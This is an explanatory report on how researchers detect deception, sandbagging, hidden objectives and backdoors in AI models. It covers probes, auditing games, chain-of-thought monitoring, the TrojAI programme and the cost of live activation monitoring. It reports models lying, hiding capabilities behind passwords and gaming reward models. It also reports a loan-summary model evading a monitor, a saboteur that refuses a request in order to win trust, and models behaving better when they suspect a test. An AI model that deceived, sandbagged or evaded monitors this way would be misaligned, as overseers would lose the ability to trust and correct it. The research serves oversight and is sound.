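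A standard linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.47 across these sets, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.84 on the model's false claims about itself when it read a deep layer. On denials of dangerous knowledge it scored 0.13, so an honest reply outscored a lie in 87 per cent of pairs. An inspector could reverse the score, but only if she knew beforehand what sort of lie to expect. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a separate probe on part of each set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. Those probes averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on other lies did not detect it.

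In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found a similar gap in four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They trained probes on cases where the model was instructed to lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of that type and 0.67 on new types. More training examples improved the first figure but tended to lower the second. They suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

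Other researchers have found probes that respond to something other than deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes evidence that Apollo-style probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may be detecting the difference between factual and creative writing. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data across 31 models, the median result got slightly worse. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports better results from restricting a probe to selected directions. In a small Llama model, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance.

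### Who decides what counts as a lie?

All these scores depend on labels, some of which are doubtful. Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one set of these questions. Its results conflicted with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 per cent of those on honest replies. The checking model also makes mistakes, but a detector's score means little if a third of the answers labelled as lies might be correct.

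A correct answer key would still not establish what the model believed or why it gave a false answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind compare a stick insect, whose shape misleads predators, an opossum, which plays dead by reflex, and a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. They want a detector for behaviour like the poker player's, but argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label that way.

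In one case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have learned to write harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same either way, so researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by telling the model that no monitor was present, and see whether the summaries changed. Prompted lies are also ambiguous. A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may have no intention of misleading anyone, and some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

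Researchers usually test these measurements on reference models they build themselves, which they call model organisms. Unlike an outside examiner, they know what they trained the model to do, but they don't necessarily know what it believes. A model trained to deny a fact, for example, may have learned only to produce the denial. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published reference models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

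The researchers therefore built thirteen models of their own from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model with published weights. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine form and mentions in its chain of thought that the user is female. The researchers kept only training examples in which the belief appeared in the chain of thought. They then tested the models on new tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The models built on the newer version of Qwen acted on the belief in 78 per cent of these tasks.

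The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies that training had instilled |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A new probe, read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

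Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie, so its scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but a threshold based on ordinary chat was wrong for these models. A fourth detector, a second model that read the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the same models. The comparison favors this detector because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought.

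Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. To prove that a reference model is lying, they must detect the lie by some other means, which excludes any lie that no method can yet detect. Thermometer calibration avoids this problem because ice melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone can measure it. Reference models are still useful for finding bad detectors, since a probe that misses known lies cannot be trusted to find unknown ones. However, reference models cannot show that a detector would work on a model that came to deceive by itself. The tests also did not cover the possibility that a model comes to defeat the measurement. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can contribute to an audit but cannot justify a claim such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal".

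### The British game of hidden underperformance

Underperformance is easier to verify than belief because it affects test scores. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do. Sandbagging matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a contest over sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

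Each sandbagger scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when its input contained a secret password, which proved that it had the ability and normally didn't use it. The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. It then had another 80, in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows the probability it assigned to sandbagging at the end of each phase. A verdict counted as correct if that probability was at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger or at most 50 per cent for a harmless model.

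| Model | What the red team had made | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one set of hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

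The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. It probably exaggerated some of its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident verdicts, but it clearly failed to distinguish the sandbagging models from the others.

The team's probes had pointed to Cedar. They gave it high deception scores across many tests, and later analysis showed that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password. The team did not rely on the probes because it could not tell whether they had detected deception or something else. This concern was reasonable, since double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. When the team asked Oak to underperform, the probe's score did not rise, so the team discarded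 that probe. Deliberately producing a known state and checking the probe's response is a rough form of calibration, and here it prevented a mistake.

The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test question and look for a jump in its score, which didn't require interpreting activations. This exposed Cedar. The same method would later have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the team suspicious of it. Retraining was therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving that a model had been underperforming.

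The contest involved one blue team and ten models, five of them in a practice round, which is too few to establish an error rate. The practice models were easier. Without white-box methods, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers among them and accused no harmless model. Taylor and colleagues add that they trained the models directly to underperform, so the models may have no concept of sandbagging. A model that arrived at the same behaviour by reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if it resisted the examiners' methods.

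### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditing is harder when auditors don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams discovered this objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that the team that failed had only black-box access. But the successful teams had access to the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show that reading activations made the difference. The same people could not repeat the exercise to find out because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* observes, they would already know the answer.

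In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit a generous ten guesses per attempt.

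The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, a black-box method in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

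In one case, the tools helped the agent notice that some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. On one version of the model, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to AI governance and so prompted the agent to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

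In another case, the agent missed evidence that a tool had found. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The white-box tools therefore performed poorly partly because of the agent, and a more capable one might use them better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges in ordinary training, in which case real audits would be harder.

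The value of white-box access also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained thousands of small classifiers to compare two kinds of audit. In the first, the auditor estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to the internal layers barely helped, because the auditor could estimate this from the outputs and mainly needed more of them. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Predictions alone detected this no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5), and access to internal layers improved detection substantially. A regulator may therefore be able to check for discrimination without activations, but might need them if it doubts the developer's honesty.

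### Sparse autoencoders and missing controls

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in direct comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked whichever of several standard methods did best on one set of examples, then scored it on another. They repeated this with probes built on sparse autoencoder features added to the candidates, which should have improved the results if the features were useful. The procedure selected these probes in 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly.

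Kantamneni and colleagues also found no consistent gain from using sparse features when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, conditions that might have favoured them. The features often did worse than a plain probe on material that differed from the training examples. Similarly, Moustafa and colleagues found that sparse features performed about as well as ordinary activations in detecting deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that such features failed to detect strategic lying in a game, although they showed some clear patterns in an insider-trading scenario.

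A deeper doubt is whether the features correspond to anything in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from features they had chosen. There were 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point combined about 20 of them, and some features appeared far more often than others. Four designs of autoencoder reconstructed the data fairly well, capturing 71 per cent of the variation. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An inspector looking for a rare state such as deception would need the features that are most likely to be missing.

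They then trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping some parts at or near random values. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, these versions should have done much worse than normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers. One of the designs was less random than it sounds, because training could turn each direction until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, the small differences suggest that good scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder's features are real.

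Maxime Méloux and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to neuroscientists who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A researcher who reports a "deception feature" should therefore show that the same procedure does not find one in an untrained network.

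Orgad and colleagues point to a related weakness: many papers do not check whether a finding holds for other models, datasets and tasks, or compare the method with simpler alternatives. Funders have begun to ask for such comparisons. Schmidt Sciences, for example, wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' study would meet that standard on familiar types of lies, where using the last layer raised the average AUROC by about 0.13. But on at least one unfamiliar type, access to the layers made detection worse.

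### How faithful is a chain of thought?

A chain of thought is the obvious alternative to a probe because people can read it. Turpin and colleagues' 2023 experiment showed that it can omit what drove an answer, and this is still true of newer models trained to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

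However, a model can copy a hint without writing out any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is much more revealing when the task is too hard to do without one. When they made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work them out step by step, the steps appeared in the text. On this view, a chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing biased a simple judgment, such as whether to recommend an applicant, but better evidence about a complicated plan.

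Cooney and colleagues' results fit this. When prompts asked models to lie, a judge that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95 on most of the newer reasoning models, higher than the probes. It scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without such reasoning. They also cite 2026 work by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues showing that reasoning models have difficulty controlling what they write in their chains of thought, which makes deliberate concealment less likely for now. But reading the chain of thought does not help when training has made the behaviour automatic, as in the British game, because the model need not reason about it.

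### Measurements before release

Developers usually publish a system card of test results with a new model. At Anthropic, much of the evidence about a model's intentions comes from transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the company's own audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

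He classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts had almost always revealed the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

In one transcript, an AI saboteur refused an employee's unauthorised request to release a model outside the company. In its chain of thought, the saboteur had questioned whether the situation was real or a test, and reasoned that refusing might win it trust for later sabotage. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

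Developers therefore try to measure whether a model detects that it is being tested. The simplest way is to count how often its output mentions a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported such mentions in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. This figure is a minimum, because a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic also looked for internal features that distinguished artificial scenarios from realistic ones, and suppressed those features while the model ran. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used verbal descriptions of activations and an attribution graph to investigate the misreported arithmetic result described earlier.

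OpenAI has relied more on the chain of thought. Its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported that a monitor reading the model's reasoning flagged deception in 2.1 per cent of responses, compared with 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. These figures could be wrong if the monitor made mistakes or the reasoning left something out. Google DeepMind published a set of tests in 2025 for what it calls situational awareness. They measure whether a model is able to work out facts about itself and its surroundings, so a model could pass them all and still not suspect that it was being tested on a particular occasion.

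In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tested how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. They altered the parts of the chain of thought in which the model wrote that it was being tested. The model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was in a test and more when it did not. This method avoids part of the ground-truth problem, because the researchers could change what the model had written and count its covert actions without knowing what it really believed.

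## What did the US TrojAI programme learn from inspecting models?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to learn whether inspectors could find backdoors in finished models. A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are easier to verify than beliefs, because whoever planted one can add the trigger and show that the model misbehaves. IARPA could therefore reliably check whether the inspectors were right.

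### From the 2019 call to the 2026 report

IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. An attacker might corrupt it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The classifier would work normally on everyone else, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem. The agencies increasingly relied on models that outsiders had trained on data too large to check, so IARPA wanted software that could examine a model without access to its training data.

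IARPA briefed potential contractors in February 2019, published its call for proposals that May and started the work in 2020. The lead contractors were the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, and several of them worked with universities. NIST ran the tests with help from three other research institutions. A second phase, added in 2022, covered more kinds of model and a new task, removing a backdoor without damaging the model. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists a trial round and 27 further rounds of testing, the last in December 2024. IARPA's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, is dated 23 January 2026.

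### How NIST tested the detectors

The testers first trained 19,264 reference models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights, and their tasks included recognising traffic signs, answering questions, identifying malware and steering an agent across a grid. The testers discarded any model that was inaccurate or had an unreliable trigger, since a detector might otherwise learn to recognise bad training instead of backdoors. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout the programme, and that many were ordinary classification errors.

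In most rounds, NIST published one set of models with labels and kept two sets hidden. Contractors used the published set to build a detector, then submitted it as a self-contained software package. NIST ran the package on its own machines, without an internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described this arrangement early in the programme. The arrangement prevented anyone from solving the problem by hand. Teams could still submit about twice a day and adjust their detectors to the results, so NIST used the second hidden set to check whether they had done so. In an image round from February 2021, some detectors did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but the testers found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the leaderboard.

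NIST originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. Researchers use the same penalty to train probes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

Suppose a detector examines ten models. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer for nine of them and to the wrong answer for the tenth. Its score is (9 × 0.105 + 2.303)/10, or about 0.33. If it had assigned 0.999 each time, the single mistake would have added 6.91 to the sum instead of 2.303, and the score would have been 0.69, no better than guessing.

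Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities. One entry from August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, nine times worse than guessing, although its AUROC of 0.71 showed that it could partly distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. NIST eventually made AUROC the main measure because it wanted to reward that ability rather than skill at adjusting probabilities. But a buyer deciding whether to approve a single model needs a reliable probability or threshold, which is closer to what cross-entropy rewarded.

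### Statistics of the weights

The contractors settled on two main approaches. The faster one, weight analysis, usually does not involve running the model. Software computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as their average, spread and largest value, in many models known to be clean or backdoored. It then trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. The method does not depend on what the inputs mean, so it works for images, text or malware. One such detector finished a malware round in about ten minutes.

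Nobody has fully explained why the method works. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a set of traffic-sign models, the overall size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than chance. The paper notes that one might have expected larger weights in a backdoored model, which must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64 per cent of the time, so the sizes did contain some information.

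Huster and colleagues got far better results from individual weights. Most of the models in a round were modified copies of a few public models, so they subtracted the public model's weights from each copy's and kept the thousand differences that best separated trojaned models from clean ones. This detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on the traffic-sign models. Training it required labelled models with the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the model being inspected, and a buyer may not have these.

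Weight analysis became less effective as models grew. In one comparison, researchers used the same data and type of trigger and found that detection worsened with size, though they warn that differences between architectures complicate the comparison. A larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights, so that each changes less. It also gives the detector more features to compare, so the detector needs more labelled models as examples, and larger models cost more to train. NIST published 1,000 models for the first image round and only 12 for the first round on large language models.

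### Reconstructing the trigger

In the slower approach, software runs the model on normal inputs and searches for a small change that pushes them all towards the same wrong answer, using gradients to see which adjustments help. Some change will fool almost any model, so the software looks for one that is unusually small or unusually effective. If it finds one, an inspector can add the same change to new inputs and watch the model fail, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model contains a trojan.

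The search can be very slow. In one round on object detection, where a model has to find and label several things in a picture, existing tools needed about 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. Text posed a different problem because software can't adjust a word slightly, as it can the colour of a pixel. The same team let the search use weighted mixtures of words, then gradually forced each mixture towards a single word.

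The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues give for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they list no figure.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
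| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Traffic-sign recognition | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Reconstruction was the more consistent approach, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful, especially as models grew. It works best when the trigger is small and has the same effect on every input. A search for a compact patch is not suited to finding a trigger that changes the colour of a whole image, for example.

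### Why success did not carry over

In the two object-detection rounds, the weight-analysis detector built by Huster and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.96 in August 2022 but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in February 2023. According to the Purdue team, the earlier round favoured classifiers trained on reference models because it used only two architectures and one set of images, while the later round used several of each. The detector may therefore have learned patterns in the earlier round that had little to do with backdoors in general.

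The testers also ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. Although all three rounds involved the same task, many detectors did well only on the round they were designed for. One team's later entries generalised better. SRI's detector for game-playing agents had an AUROC of 0.99 in one grid world and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a related one. Moving from images to language was much harder. Teams could often keep the general idea, but they had to do substantial work to adapt it to different data and model structures.

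Detectors were also extremely sensitive to how the testers had trained the reference models, including the number of passes through the data and the size of each weight adjustment. This suggests that the detectors were measuring more than the presence of a backdoor. NIST's *Results* page therefore warns that a leaderboard score describes performance on one dataset, not a detector's general quality. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gain was less dependable on the second hidden set.

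### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker, by learning a shortcut from its training data, like the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural Trojans, and an adversary could exploit them. In their hypothetical example, a classifier of aerial images has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army builds a pitch on its base to get the base classified as a school.

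Natural backdoors can cause false alarms, because software that searches for a planted trigger may find one of these shortcuts instead. To measure this risk, the testers searched for patches that would fool the traffic-sign models from the September 2022 round. In backdoored models, they often found the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. The remaining small patches worked at most 80 per cent of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural backdoors had not distorted the scores in that round.

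The testers also looked for natural backdoors directly, by searching for irrelevant circumstances that changed a model's error rate. The model sorted satellite images into about sixty categories. Its error rate for military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors in images taken between eight and nine in the morning. The testers picked the most extreme result from many possible time windows, which exaggerates its significance, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

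A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but not that someone put it there. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to approve the model. An intelligence agency investigating sabotage would need other evidence, such as records of who trained the model and on what data.

### What interpretability added

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried to see how a backdoor works inside a model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each layer of two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". If a feature represented the backdoor, adding the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

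In several layers it did. But the researchers had also tested a control, "talkative", a harmless word that appears about as often as the trigger, and it produced the same effect. They therefore could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. They suggest that training the autoencoder with some knowledge of the backdoor might work better, although an inspector would not normally have that knowledge.

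Linear probes gave clearer results. The researchers took 40 language models, ran them on text with and without the triggers, and trained a probe on each layer to detect when a backdoor was active. For each backdoor they recorded the AUROC of the best layer, and the median was 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results somewhat inflates this median. Most probes stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, which suggests that the relevant signal appears early.

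When the comparison texts contained nothing resembling the trigger, probes did well even on the model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, probably because they were just detecting the trigger. As a control, the researchers added the trigger's last word to the comparison texts. Probes on the initial representation then did no better than chance, while probes on later layers still worked.

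The probes also worked better when the testers had trained the backdoor so that the planted response always came straight after the trigger. Their average AUROC was 0.998 in that case, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. In both cases the researchers needed examples containing the trigger, so the method could help monitor a known backdoor but could not find an unknown one.

### Why language models remain unsolved

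The winning detector in April 2024, from the Purdue team, got a perfect score on large language models, but this alone does not show that the programme had solved the problem for them. The detector searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tried each possible first token and checked whether the model continued with suspiciously high confidence. The method's average AUROC was 0.98 across 125 language models, most of which the team had trained itself.

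NIST's round was easier than it looked. Its triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and the models had learned them so thoroughly that their output revealed them. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", for instance, would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". The hidden set also contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still flag none of them about one time in eleven.

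The testers had also included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A less reliable backdoor can still be dangerous if an attacker has many chances to use it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

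Reese and colleagues call large language models "an unsolved security challenge". There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger may be an abstract topic or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. The programme did not test models with more than 9 billion weights, models trained to reason at length or AI agents. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built language models with backdoors and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. Sometimes the training made the models recognise their triggers more precisely.

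Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with access to the weights could not find it. Nobody has shown that this stronger result applies to today's language models, but it rules out a detector that works on every model.

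An inspector who cannot find a backdoor might still try to neutralise it. NIST scored such repairs by multiplying together the share of the trigger's success that the repair removed and the share of ordinary performance that survived. If the trigger worked every time before the repair and 20 per cent of the time after it, while accuracy fell from 90 to 81 per cent, the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best method for images scored at least 0.94. In the language-model results that Reese and colleagues report, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. The sample program that NIST gave every team scored 0.45.

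### Lessons for later programmes

Reese and colleagues consider hidden test data crucial to the programme's success, because it let testers try detectors on triggers and models that the detectors' builders had never seen. The reference models were the main expense, and they became harder to produce as models grew. A later programme would need to budget for them from the start. It should also keep whole types of backdoor and architecture out of the published data, because if the hidden set closely resembles the published one, a detector can score well by learning the peculiarities of that round.

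The proportion of backdoored models also affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. If half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. A programme meant to guide purchases should therefore report false positive rates at a stated threshold and test many more clean models than backdoored ones.

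Fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped, though its published datasets have supported work around the world. The final report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or certification body for models in critical systems. It also recommends checking where models and data came from, filtering inputs and monitoring continuously, since no single safeguard is enough.

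Researchers could use the same test design for other hidden properties if they can establish the right answer independently. They can do this for sandbagging, as the passwords in the British auditing game showed, but not yet for deception, because nobody can independently check what a model believes.

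## What would routine monitoring of internal states require?

TrojAI's inspectors examined finished models before deployment. Routine monitoring instead means checking a model's activations during everyday use and intervening when they look wrong. This requires a defined state to watch for, access to the activations, enough computing power and storage, a threshold for raising an alarm, people with authority to act on alarms, and a way to retest the monitor whenever the model changes. Google and Anthropic already meet many of these requirements for one purpose, catching users who try to misuse their models.

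### A state to watch for

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google now runs in public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic for detecting conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

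Both teams could label their examples by having people or other models read the text. Google's security experts collected attack requests, along with harmless questions that resemble them, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probes read activations, but they detect something about the conversation that a reviewer can confirm. Nobody can yet use this method to label examples of a model secretly planning to deceive its developer. The live probes are therefore good evidence that large-scale monitoring can work, but only for states that people can check by reading.

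The definition also has to be specific. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors on cases that might break a regulation. One of them, GradSafe, compares a model's gradients on a new case with its gradients on reference examples. It did no better than chance when the reference examples were about general safety, but with sixteen pairs of examples about compliance, it beat all the ready-made safety filters in the comparison, which were also designed for general safety. A regulator who ordered companies to monitor for "harmful states" would probably get detectors for whatever harms each company already had examples of.

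### Access, computing power and storage

A probe reads activations while the model runs, so whoever operates the servers has to install it. A bank that uses a vendor's model through an API receives only text. To monitor activations, the bank would have to run a model with published weights on its own machines or persuade the vendor to supply the probe's scores.

Probes are attractive because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. The 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama have 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers per token. A linear probe on one layer does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 16,000 operations per token. Probing all 80 layers takes about 1.3 million operations. The model does about 140 billion, two for each weight, so probing every layer adds only about 0.001% to the computation.

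Having a second language model read every conversation costs far more than using a probe to decide which conversations need a closer look. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25 per cent. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra cost of Anthropic's newer system, which uses a probe in this way, at roughly 1 per cent.

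Storage is a bigger problem. If each activation takes two bytes, all the layers together produce

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes per token, compared with about 16 kilobytes for one layer and four or five bytes for the text itself. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would produce about 13 petabytes of activations a day from all its layers. One layer would produce 164 terabytes.

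Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk while designing a probe, which is practical because their probes read a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes worked best when they read every layer, and they recommend running the model again to regenerate the activations instead of storing them.

A live probe can delete each token's activations as soon as it has read them. Anthropic's probe keeps only a running average of its scores, which also stops one odd token from setting off an alarm. Some of Google's probes give certain tokens more weight than others. Kramár and colleagues show that such a probe still needs to remember only two numbers for each average it keeps: the average so far, $A$, and the total weight so far, $Z$. When a token arrives with score $v$ and weight $u$, the new values are

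$$Z' = Z + u, \qquad A' = A + \frac{u}{Z'}\,(v - A)$$

If the average is 0.2 on a total weight of 6, and the next token has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 3, the total weight becomes 9 and the average 0.4.

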